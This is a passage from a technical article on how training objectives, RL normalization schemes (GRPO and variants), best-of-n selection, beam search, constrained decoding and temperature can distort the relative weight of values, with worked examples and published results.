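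Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula does not contain it. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, GRPO kept producing longer answers even after the reward had almost stopped rising. With Dr. GRPO, the length levelled off, and wrong answers on test problems were much shorter. Researchers had often taken growing length as a sign that a model was learning to reason, but the algorithm may have caused part of that growth.

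*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO for both problems. According to the guide, dividing by the standard deviation gives larger advantages to very easy and very hard prompts. More precisely, only the rarer kind of answer to these prompts gets a large advantage. If 1% of the answers in a very large group are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 10 and each wrong one about −0.1.

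### When different prompts carry different values

Changing the weights of prompts also changes the weights of values if some values are at stake only on certain prompts. Tang, Kan and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Plan-R1*, where they used GRPO to train a planner for self-driving cars. The planner generates a route as a sequence of small movements, much as a language model generates text. Its reward is a weighted sum of scores for comfort, speed and progress, but it falls to zero if the car collides or leaves the road, so safety takes absolute priority.

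After initial training on human driving, nearly 80% of the groups of planned routes contained no safety violation, so their routes differed only in things like comfort. A simplified example shows what GRPO does with such groups. In one traffic situation, seven of eight routes earn a reward of 1, and the eighth ends in a collision and earns 0. In another, all eight routes are safe, but four earn 1 and the other four, which are slightly less comfortable, earn 0.99.

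| Situation | Difference in reward | Standard deviation | Difference in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route ends in a collision | 1 | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| Half the routes are slightly less comfortable | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2.0 |

The reward makes avoiding the collision 100 times as important as the small gain in comfort. After the division, avoiding the collision is only 1.5 times as important, as if the weight of comfort had been multiplied by 66. The division does not change the weights within each situation, but most situations involve no danger, so comfort dominates training as a whole.

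Tang and colleagues compared GRPO with a version that divides every group by the same constant. On each measure in the table, 100 is the best possible score:

| Training | Collision avoidance | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driving data only | 94.83 | 91.64 | 85.61 |
| With GRPO | 93.87 | 94.11 | 88.65 |
| With a constant divisor | 97.32 | 91.94 | 91.23 |

GRPO improved the planner's overall score but made collisions slightly more common, although the reward prioritized safety. Replacing GRPO's divisor with a constant produced a safer planner from the same reward. This is strong evidence of a value distortion, because only the optimizer changed.

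A constant divisor leaves small differences small, which can let other parts of the objective dominate. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model and a bonus for varied output, and neither depends on how the answers scored. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied. The push from the task reward grew with the variation, while the push from these extra terms stayed about the same. The extra terms therefore dominated on prompts with almost no variation, and the model drifted toward stock phrases that did not depend on the prompt. Skipping such prompts improved results. The self-driving planner, however, would lose many of the safe situations from which it learns about comfort if they were skipped in the same way.

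### The reward that varies most

Within a single prompt, the reward that varies most among the answers has the most influence on training. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that if the rewards are unrelated, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma},$$

where σ_i is the standard deviation of that reward and σ is that of the total. If one reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 5, the total has √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage mostly reflects the second reward.

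This follows from adding the rewards. A weighted sum treats a point of one reward as worth a fixed number of points of another, so a reward that varies by five points matters more than one that varies by one. GRPO's division is not the cause, since dividing by a single number does not change a correlation, and the same formula holds for Dr. GRPO. Whether the larger reward's greater influence is a mistake depends on whether the developer chose the scales deliberately.

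Ichihara and colleagues trained small language models to translate English into "easily readable Japanese". One reward measured accuracy against a reference translation, and the other measured readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. A Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. It answered one request with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy.

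Their alternative, MO-GRPO, divides each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them up. The table shows average results for the Llama model. The last column shows how often another language model preferred the translation to the one from before training, so 50% means no improvement.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Sum | Preferred translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 50% |
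| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 35.6% |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1.40 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 68.8% |

MO-GRPO produced the best translations, but GRPO achieved the highest sum of rewards, which was the stated training objective. The same was true of the other two models tested on Japanese. The objective was flawed because its readability measure gives English text a high score and the sum lets readability outweigh accuracy.

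A test of translation into Chinese supports this reading. Before training, 14.7% of the Llama model's translations were not in Chinese. The share rose to 68.7% after training with GRPO and fell to 5.6% with MO-GRPO. Adding a large penalty for text in the wrong language reduced it to 1.2% with GRPO and 0.6% with MO-GRPO, and the judge preferred these translations to the original model's 71.5% and 74.0% of the time, respectively. Correcting the objective thus removed most of the difference between the two algorithms.

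In another experiment, the problem came from the optimizer. An agent chose among 50 options, each with three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. All three rewards had the same best option on average, so no choice of positive weights could change the right answer. GRPO and Dr. GRPO still learned more slowly than MO-GRPO, because noise from the first reward obscured the more precise information in the others.

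### A weight that seems to do nothing

A developer who sees one reward dominate will probably lower its weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *GDPO* with a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that solves competition mathematics. An answer earned one point for being correct and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained separate models with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

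On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the original model exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of answers. Training with GRPO and equal weights reduced this rate to 2.1%. Cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the rate by less than half a percentage point, and it rose clearly only when the weight was cut to 0.25.

Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to brevity being much easier to learn than mathematics, so that the model learns it first whatever the weights are. In a smaller model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 training steps while correctness fell, which fits this explanation.

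But an exact optimizer might have responded in much the same way. A long answer loses the length reward for certain and gains only a better chance of being correct. If the weight on length is w, and the chance of being correct is p_S for a short answer and p_L for a long one, writing at length pays only if

$$p_L - p_S > w.$$

With a weight of 1, extra length never increases the total reward. With a weight of 0.5, it does so only on problems where it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points, and with 0.25, by more than 25 points. Accuracy on AIME was 55.4% before training and 50.2% with short answers, which suggests that such problems are uncommon. Changing a weight is a useful test of an optimizer only if we know how much the exact optimum would change.

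The researchers then gave the length reward only to answers that were also correct. This restored control, and lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the number of long answers. The new rule also changes when a long answer pays:

$$p_L > (1+w)\,p_S.$$

A model might solve a problem 30% of the time with a short answer and 50% of the time with a long one. Under the original reward, the short answer is better at all four weights. Under the conditioned reward, the long answer is better when w is below 0.67. The weight now affects which answer is better partly because it has a different meaning in the conditioned reward.

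| Length reward | Algorithm | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For every short answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For every short answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| For short, correct answers | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditioned reward and their own algorithm, GDPO, the model was more accurate than before training and rarely exceeded the limit.

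### What normalizing each reward does to the weights

Like MO-GRPO, GDPO normalizes each reward separately. It then applies the stated weights, adds up the results and rescales them across the whole training batch. Before this last step, the advantage is

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{R_{i,j} - \operatorname{mean}(R_i)}{\sigma_i},$$

where R_{i,j} is the score of answer j on reward i. A point of reward i therefore counts for w_i/σ_i instead of w_i. Suppose safety has twice the weight of style, half the answers pass the style check, and one in 100 fails the safety check. In a large group, the standard deviations are about 0.5 and 0.1, so safety counts ten times as much as style instead of twice. If only one answer in 10,000 is unsafe, it counts 100 times as much.

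A developer may welcome this normalization, since a rare failure keeps its influence. But it also enlarges trivial differences in a reward that hardly varies. And it cancels any weight the developer builds into the reward itself, because multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its standard deviation by ten. The original form of MO-GRPO gives all rewards equal weight after normalization. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that this can be a problem when priorities differ, as with safety and style, and suggest weighting the normalized rewards.

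In one of their experiments, they trained models to follow general instructions, using a quality score that favours long answers and a second reward for matching the length of a reference answer. For a model from the Qwen family, the sum of the two rewards was 5.97 before training, 6.17 after GRPO, 6.58 after Dr. GRPO and 5.95 after MO-GRPO. MO-GRPO therefore did not increase the sum, which was the stated objective. The researchers still consider its result the right one, because the rewards conflict and MO-GRPO sacrificed neither. That goal is reasonable, but it differs from maximizing the sum.

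They also tried measuring each reward's average and standard deviation once, before training, and using those figures throughout. This prevented the collapse into easy text almost as well as MO-GRPO did. With a fixed rescaling, the developer can see the resulting weights and correct them, but the figures vary between types of text, which can make training unstable.

Removing the division by the standard deviation can also fail. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a reward of 0 or 1 for the right output format. After training, 76.3% of outputs had the right format with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. Without the division, none did, although the model learned the task about as well as with GRPO. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, but the different scales of the rewards may also have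 contributed. When the answers to a prompt differ only in format, GRPO's division enlarges that difference to a size comparable to the differences in correctness on other prompts. Without the division, it stays small by comparison.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the stated weights and change only the number by which GRPO divides. The usual standard deviation depends mostly on whichever reward has the largest scale. They replace it with

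$$\sqrt{\sum_l \sum_m \rho_{lm}},$$

where ρ_lm is the correlation between rewards l and m within the group, and each reward that varies has a correlation of 1 with itself. Two unrelated rewards give a divisor of 1.41, and two that always rise and fall together give 2. The divisor is the same for every answer in a group, so CorrGRPO changes the balance between prompts but not the balance between rewards within a prompt, as Hu and colleagues point out. It would not have stopped the translation model from preferring readability on a given sentence.

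CorrGRPO still gave better results in many of the tests. A 7-billion-parameter programming model trained with it solved 24.1% of 228 test problems, compared with 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO, although fewer of its programs ran without errors than with GRPO. In a test of agents that had to finish tasks while resisting malicious instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model's combined score for usefulness and security was 60% with GRPO and 90% with CorrGRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model showed no improvement on the same test (80.3% and 79.6%).

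With only one reward, the new divisor is always 1, which is the same as not dividing. Some of the gain may therefore come from dropping the standard deviation rather than from the correlations. A comparison with Dr. GRPO would settle this, but the main experiments do not include one.

Multiplying rewards avoids the problem of scale. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies an answer's quality score by a measure of how much it differs from the others in its group. Doubling the scale of either factor doubles every product and leaves their ranking unchanged. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for quality alone reduced the average number of distinct answers in a standard test from 5.28 to 2.08. Training with the product instead gave an average of 5.49, and the model's quality ratings were also higher. The drop to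 2.08 did not distort the stated weights, because the reward for quality alone gave diversity no weight.

### Preference collapse

Diversity can also disappear because an optimizer follows its objective perfectly. To train a model on human preferences, developers usually maximize the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, which is the model before this stage of training:

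$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here π gives the probability of each answer, D_KL measures how far these probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β is the weight of the penalty. The exact optimum, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) recall in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, is

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

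Suppose 60% of people prefer that a model suggest coffee rather than tea. The standard reward model represents this as a reward difference of ln(60/40), or 0.405. If the reference model suggests both equally often, the trained model's odds in favour of coffee are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

| Penalty weight β | Coffee : tea at the exact optimum |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60 : 40 |
| 0.5 | 69 : 31 |
| 0.1 | 98 : 2 |
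| 0 | 100 : 0 |

With β = 0.1, a 60:40 split in people's preferences becomes 98:2 in the model, even with an accurate reward model and a perfect optimizer. A weaker optimizer would do less harm here. Training that starts at 50:50 passes through 60:40 before reaching 98:2, so stopping early could bring the model closer to people's actual preferences.

Xiao and colleagues are mainly concerned with lopsided reference models, which cause problems even when β is 1. If the reference model suggests tea 90% of the time, the optimal model suggests it 86% of the time, although most people prefer coffee. If the reference model suggests tea 99% of the time, the optimal figure is 98.5%. They call the extreme case, in which the minority view practically disappears, *preference collapse*. When they compared pairs of answers from real models, the reference model usually gave almost all the probability to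 one of the two. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with every additional token.

Whether 60:40 is the right target depends on the question. For a choice of drink or a matter of opinion, a developer may want the model's answers to reflect the split among raters. But if 60% of raters prefer the correct answer to a factual question, the model should give that answer every time. The usual objective does not distinguish between these cases.

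To match the split, Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a bonus for varied answers, −log π(y). The optimum is then proportional to e^r(y), which gives exactly 60:40 regardless of the reference model's probabilities. In practice, the new objective also gave some probability to the enormous number of meaningless texts, and one small model produced gibberish. The researchers therefore kept the old penalty for answers that are very unlikely under the reference model. Compared with standard training, this reduced the distance between the models' preferences and the reward model's by 29% for one model and 41% for another.

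## How text sampling and selection favour some qualities over others

Training determines how probable each text is, but a separate procedure picks the text that a user sees. A language model assigns every text x a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p(x) = \prod_t p(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where x_{<t} stands for the tokens before position t. No program can compare all texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible texts of 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe, as Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. Programs therefore write one token at a time, and they often write several texts and keep one. Both shortcuts can change how much each quality of a text counts.

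### Keeping the best of several answers

Best-of-n sampling often keeps the answer with the highest weighted sum of scores. Suppose a program scores answers for accuracy and friendliness and weights the two equally. Across a model's answers to a question, the two scores are unrelated, with standard deviations of 1 point for accuracy and 3 points for friendliness. With 16 candidates, the answer the program keeps is on average 5.0 points friendlier than a typical answer, but only 0.56 points more accurate.

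These figures assume that the scores follow a normal distribution. If S is the covariance matrix of the scores and w the vector of weights, a candidate's total has a standard deviation of √(w^⊤Sw). The highest of n totals lies on average M_n standard deviations above the mean, where M_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal numbers. It is 1.77 for 16 candidates and 3.24 for 1,000. For every point by which a total exceeds the average, term i exceeds its own average by (Sw)_i/(w^⊤Sw) points on average. The expected gain in term i is therefore

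$$\frac{(Sw)_i}{\sqrt{w^{\top} S w}}\; M_n .$$

In the example, the variances are 1 and 9, so the total has a variance of 10 and friendliness supplies nine tenths of the gain. The table shows what happens with other weights and other candidates, always with n = 16:

| Weights, accuracy : friendliness | Standard deviations | Correlation | Gain in accuracy | Gain in friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
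| 1 : 1 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 1 : 1 | 2.24 and 2.24 | 0 | 2.79 | 2.79 |
| 9 : 1 | 1 and 3 | 0 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 0 : 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 5.30 |
| 0 : 1 | 1 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.88 | 5.30 |
| 1 : 1 | 1 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.33 | 5.01 |

The selection rule picks the candidate with the highest total under the stated weights, so the distortion comes from the candidates themselves. If the model's answers varied equally in accuracy and friendliness, with the same spread in the total, the same rule would improve both by 2.79 points. To get the original split from those more balanced candidates, the rule would have to give friendliness nine times the weight of accuracy. An exact optimizer would consider every possible text, including much more accurate ones that the model rarely writes.

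Sampling more candidates doesn't correct the balance, because M_n multiplies both gains. With 1,000 candidates, the gains are 1.02 and 9.2, still a ratio of 1 to 9. But real scores usually have a maximum. Once many candidates reach the top of the friendliness scale, the choice among them depends only on accuracy, and a larger search starts to correct the balance.

A term with no weight also changes if it is correlated with the others. When the program selects for friendliness alone, accuracy rises or falls by 0.88 points, depending on the sign of the correlation. With a correlation of −0.5, accuracy falls even when the two have equal weight. Plant and animal breeders have long dealt with this effect. *Efficiency of a Constrained Linear Genomic Selection Index* uses the same formula for the gain in each trait of a crop, apart from a factor for the time between selection cycles. *Genetic parameters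 and potential of reducing tail and ear damage in pigs* predicts side effects by multiplying the gain in the selected trait by its genetic correlation with the other trait.

Rescaling the scores, as with the rewards in GRPO training, can keep the most variable one from dominating. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) does this when selecting among generated videos. In the example, dividing each score by its standard deviation gives gains of 1.25 points in accuracy and 3.75 in friendliness, but changes the stated weights to 3:1.

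Selection can't supply a quality that no candidate has. If one answer in 1,000 has it, 16 candidates contain no such answer 98% of the time. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a guarantee that depends on this. Its method draws one of the n candidates at random, with higher odds for better rewards. As n grows, the result approaches the exact optimum of the usual objective, which rewards good answers but penalizes moving away from the original model. For rewards r between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight λ, the average reward falls short of the optimum by a share of at most

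$$\frac{M}{M+n}, \qquad M = \frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\lambda}]} - 1 .$$

Suppose good answers earn 1, all others earn 0, and λ is 0.1. With 16 candidates, the shortfall is at most 36% if a tenth of the model's answers are good (M = 9), and at most 98% if one in 1,000 is good (M ≈ 956).

All of this assumes that the scores are right. When they are wrong, choosing from more candidates can lower true quality, which is an example of Goodhart's law. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use the same kind of calculation to show how much true quality a faulty scorer loses. In their tests on school mathematics, a small Llama model reached 79.3% accuracy at the best number of candidates but only 71.5% with 512. Subtracting points from unusual answers, on which the scorer is less reliable, raised accuracy with 512 candidates to 81.1%. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves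 that if a scorer's random errors are larger for some answers than for others, selection from a very large number of candidates ends up choosing the answers with the largest errors, which can be worse than picking an answer at random.

### Beam search and gendered pronouns

Translation programs traditionally looked for the most probable translation instead of sampling one. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial translations (the beam width), often around ten. At each step, it extends each of them by every possible token and keeps the most probable results. With a width of one, it is *greedy* decoding, which always takes the most probable next token.

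If a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40% in otherwise identical sentences, sampling produces "she" 40% of the time, while a search for the most probable text never does. Roberts, Liang and colleagues measured this effect in German-to-English translations in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (2020). Sampling produced "she" in 35% of the places where the human translation had it, and "her" in 33%. With beam search, an approximate search for the most probable text, the figures were 4% and 2%. Beam search also replaced these words with male pronouns more often than sampling did, and never replaced male pronouns with female ones.

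The two systems differed in training as well as search. To compare them at equal quality, the researchers stopped training the beam search model after a third of an epoch, which lowered its BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, to match the other system's. Models tend to learn rare words late in training, so the shorter training could explain part of the gap.

Tests with fully trained models avoid this problem and show a shift in the same direction. Beam search increased the share of male pronouns in English, where they were more common in the training data. In translations into German, it increased the share of "sie", which can mean "she", "they" or "you" and is more common than "er" ("he"). Beam search therefore seems to favour whichever form is more common, rather than male pronouns.

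An exact search for the most probable text would also choose "he" every time in the 60:40 example. The loss of "she" is a value distortion only if the goal was to reproduce the model's probabilities. If the goal was to find the single most probable translation, the loss comes from the objective, as in preference collapse. Roberts and colleagues didn't run an exact search, so their results can't show how much beam search adds to the loss. Sampling has a drawback too, since it lowered the fully trained model's BLEU score by 14 points.

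### Masking forbidden tokens

Programs that read a model's output often need it in a strict format, such as JSON or a database query. *Constrained decoding* enforces the format by *masking*. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 100%. This guarantees that every finished text is valid, but it can change how likely the valid texts are relative to one another.

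Suppose a medical form accepts only "stay home" and "see doctor". A model is equally likely to start with "stay" or "see". After "stay", it continues with "home" 90% of the time. After "see", it continues with "doctor" 10% of the time and otherwise with "pharmacist", which the form doesn't accept.

| Answer | Model's own probability | Share of the valid answers | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay home | 45% | 90% | 50% |
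| See doctor | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Anything else | 50% | – | – |

Masking allows both first words, since each can lead to a valid answer, and then forces the only permitted ending. "See doctor" becomes five times as likely as it should be. *AdapTrack* (2025) defines undistorted decoding as keeping the ratio between the probabilities of any two valid texts unchanged. Here, masking changes that ratio from 9:1 to 1:1.

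*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule. If a_t(x) is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step t, masking produces a valid text x with probability

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\prod_t a_t(x)} .$$

The smaller the permitted share at each step, the larger the boost. Masking therefore favours valid texts that begin in ways the model would usually have continued differently. It can even favour some valid texts over others that were equally likely before masking. In an example from *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026), a model writes three random binary digits, and the rule requires exactly one 1. The valid texts 001, 010 and 100 should be equally likely, at one third each, but masking gives them probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. This is because the first digit is 1 half the time, and masking then forces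 the other two to be 0.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, derive the correction. Each possible next token needs an extra factor c, the probability that the model would go on to produce a valid text if it continued without masking:

$$q^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; c(x_{\le t}) .$$

On the medical form, c is 0.9 for "stay" and 0.1 for "see", which restores the 9:1 ratio. Ordinary masking effectively sets c to 1 for every start that could still lead to a valid text.

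Computing c exactly would require a sum over all possible continuations, so Park and colleagues estimate it with an algorithm called ASAp. It starts with the same values as masking, writes a text, and uses the probability that the mask removed to lower its estimates for the beginnings of that text. If ASAp writes "see doctor" first, its estimate for "see" drops from 1 to 0.1, and the chance of "see" in the next attempt falls from 50% to 9%. After it has also written "stay home", the chance of "see" rises to exactly 10%.

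Masking can greatly change how often a real model produces a given kind of output. When Park and colleagues asked Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1, it complied about 90% of the time. They then restricted its output to 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that start with 1. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because about half started with 0 and could then only become 00000. ASAp corrected this within 75 attempts.

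On two sets of more realistic programming tasks, ASAp came closer to the model's own probabilities than masking did, but on some tasks it had barely improved after 2,000 attempts. It wrote correct programs 38% more often than masking on one set and 73% less often on the other. On one task, 1,588 of its 2,000 programs were correct, compared with 12 for masking, while on another only 69 were correct, compared with 363. Matching the model's probabilities more closely doesn't help when the model gives most of its probability to wrong programs.

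Later work has made the correction faster. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, and proposes a different sampling method. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a small program to predict c. They let the model write 1,000 texts without masking and record which are valid. The program learns to predict validity from the state of the format-checking software, which masking tools already track. The resulting probabilities were four to five times closer to the correct ones than with masking, by a standard measure of distance. Writing took at most 25% longer than with masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking.

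Masking may lower accuracy less than asking for a format does. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave six open-weight models questions in mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6 points. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss. Three recent commercial models lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. But when the provider's software enforced XML on one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, its accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points.

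Masking can also improve results. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) finds that it helps small models more than large ones when the constraint matches the task. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) offers a proof that masking does no harm if the prompt and the expected format stay the same. But benchmark results can't show whether masking changes how often each valid answer appears, because they measure only correctness. On the medical form, both answers are valid, and what matters is how often patients receive each one.

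### Lower temperature and sharper texts

Developers often make a model's output less random by lowering its *temperature* τ. The program raises the probability of each possible next token to the power α = 1/τ, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. This makes likely tokens likelier, but it doesn't always do the same for likely texts, because the program rescales separately at each step.

Suppose a model answers a question with "No" 40% of the time. Otherwise it says "Yes" and adds one of three equally likely reasons, so each of these longer answers has a probability of 20%. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the token probabilities. The alternative is to square the probabilities of whole texts and then rescale them together.

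| Answer | Original | Temperature 0.5 | Whole texts squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 40% | 31% | 57% |
| "Yes", with any one of the reasons | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| "Yes" in total | 60% | 69% | 43% |

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable text less likely, while squaring whole texts makes it more likely. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) expresses the difference in a formula. Sharpening whole texts gives p(x)^α/Z, with the same Z for every text, while a lower temperature gives

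$$\frac{p(x)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t(x_{<t})} .$$

Z_t is the sum of the raised probabilities at step t. It is small when many tokens are about equally likely, so dividing by it boosts texts that pass through uncertain steps. In the example, Z_t is one third after "Yes", which triples the share of each of the longer answers. Masking involves the same kind of division at every step.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, argue that sharpening whole texts suits reasoning better than sharpening one token at a time, because a likely first step can lead to many continuations that are each unlikely. For a yes-or-no question, sharpening whole texts can be the worse choice. The model gives "Yes" a probability of 60%, but sharpening whole texts makes "Yes" the minority answer, only because the model can finish it in three ways. Which method distorts the model's judgment depends on whether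 the developer cares about the text or its meaning.

No program can sharpen whole texts exactly, because that would require computing the probability of every possible text. Karan and Du's program repeatedly picks a random position in a text, rewrites everything after it, and uses the two versions' probabilities to decide which to keep. Without further training, a model sampled this way nearly matched a GRPO-trained model on competition mathematics and outperformed it on programming. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) and *Power-SMC* (2026) describe faster methods.

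Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that such samplers don't reach their target with a realistic amount of computing. Power-SMC writes many texts in parallel and regularly replaces low-weight texts with copies of the others. In a run with 64 texts and α = 4, the weight was concentrated on the equivalent of about eight texts after 64 tokens, and the finished texts descended from only six different beginnings. Although α is meant to control the sharpening, the sampler produced texts of about the same probability whether α was 1.5, 2 or 4.

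Talwar and colleagues largely reproduced the improvements with a much simpler method, which generates several texts and regularly keeps the most probable beginnings. When they trained a model to match the sharpened probabilities more faithfully, gains appeared only for some models and tasks. The samplers therefore seem to succeed by finding a very probable text rather than by matching the sharpened probabilities, which was the stated goal.

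### When exact search returns an empty text

The most probable text can be a bad one. Stahlberg and Byrne translated 2,169 sentences with a program that always finds the most probable translation. Every added token lowers a text's probability, so the program can discard a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was an empty text.

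| Search | BLEU score | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

An empty text can be more probable than a good translation if the translation is long. If each token of a good translation has a probability of 80%, a translation of 20 tokens has a probability of 1.2%, and one of 40 tokens has 0.013%. An empty text with a probability of 0.1% is less probable than the shorter translation but more probable than the longer one. In the experiment, the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

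Beam search avoids returning an empty translation because it discards candidates early. After one step, the ten most probable first words are usually all more probable than ending the text immediately, so beam search drops the empty text before the longer translations have lost much probability. Widening the beam found more probable translations, but they were shorter and had lower BLEU scores.

Beam search distorts the objective under the definition used so far, because it systematically favours texts longer than the exact optimum. But the objective was faulty here, and the distortion partly compensated for the fault. A developer who tuned the search only to find the most probable text more often would have made the translations worse.

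Changing the objective recovered most of the quality lost under exact search. On the sentences for which the longer computations finished, about half of the total, exact search scored 27.2 and beam search 37.0. When Stahlberg and Byrne divided each translation's log probability by its length, exact search rose to 36.4. Forbidding very short translations did not work, because many of the results were still less than half as long as the original sentence. This suggests that the models were biased towards short translations in general and that the empty text was the extreme case.

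The problem was less severe in a stronger model from the same period, but that model still gave the empty text the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) concluded that researchers should evaluate a translation model separately from its search algorithm, because search errors can hide flaws in the model. The same concern applies to the newer work on sharpening. As α grows, the sharpening target approaches the single most probable text, which is what Stahlberg and Byrne's program returned. The samplers that Talwar and colleagues examined only choose among texts that the model is fairly likely to write, so their good results don't show that the most probable text would be a good answer.

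## Testing whether the optimizer or the objective is at fault

Stahlberg and Byrne could trace the empty translations to the model's probabilities because their search always found the most probable text. Someone who saw only the translations would not have known whether the model or the search caused the empty ones. Auditors often have the same problem, because they can observe many decisions but know little about the objective or the procedure behind them.

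### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a decision maker as a reward function R, which gives its goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

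Suppose a program always splits 10 units 6:4 between A and B. All of these explanations fit:

| Objective | Planner |
|---|---|
| ln a + ln b | Serves A first and stops too early |
| 3 ln a + 2 ln b | Finds the exact optimum |
| −3 ln a − 2 ln b | Minimizes what it should maximize |
| Every split scores 0 | Always returns 6:4 |

More observations don't help. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the decision maker would do in every situation.

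Choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits the behaviour doesn't reliably identify a person's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A planner that always produces this behaviour, whatever the reward, takes hardly longer to describe than the behaviour, so it gives one of the simplest explanations. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is probably longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture this. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward in such an account hardly changes its length, so simplicity also can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite.

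Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what counts as a sensible goal or an understandable mistake. People rely on these assumptions whenever they judge that someone acted against their own interests.

The problem is much smaller for software, because an auditor can often read the objective and run the optimizer again. If the objective in the code is ln a + ln b, only the first explanation in the table remains possible. An auditor who has the optimizer but not the objective can test the optimizer on other objectives to find systematic errors. A program that always returns 6:4 will do so even with weights of 1:9, and one that minimizes will give A nothing when told to maximize A's share. The code doesn't show whether the written objective is what people wanted, so the auditor still has to ask them and interpret their answers.

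### Scoring a better answer

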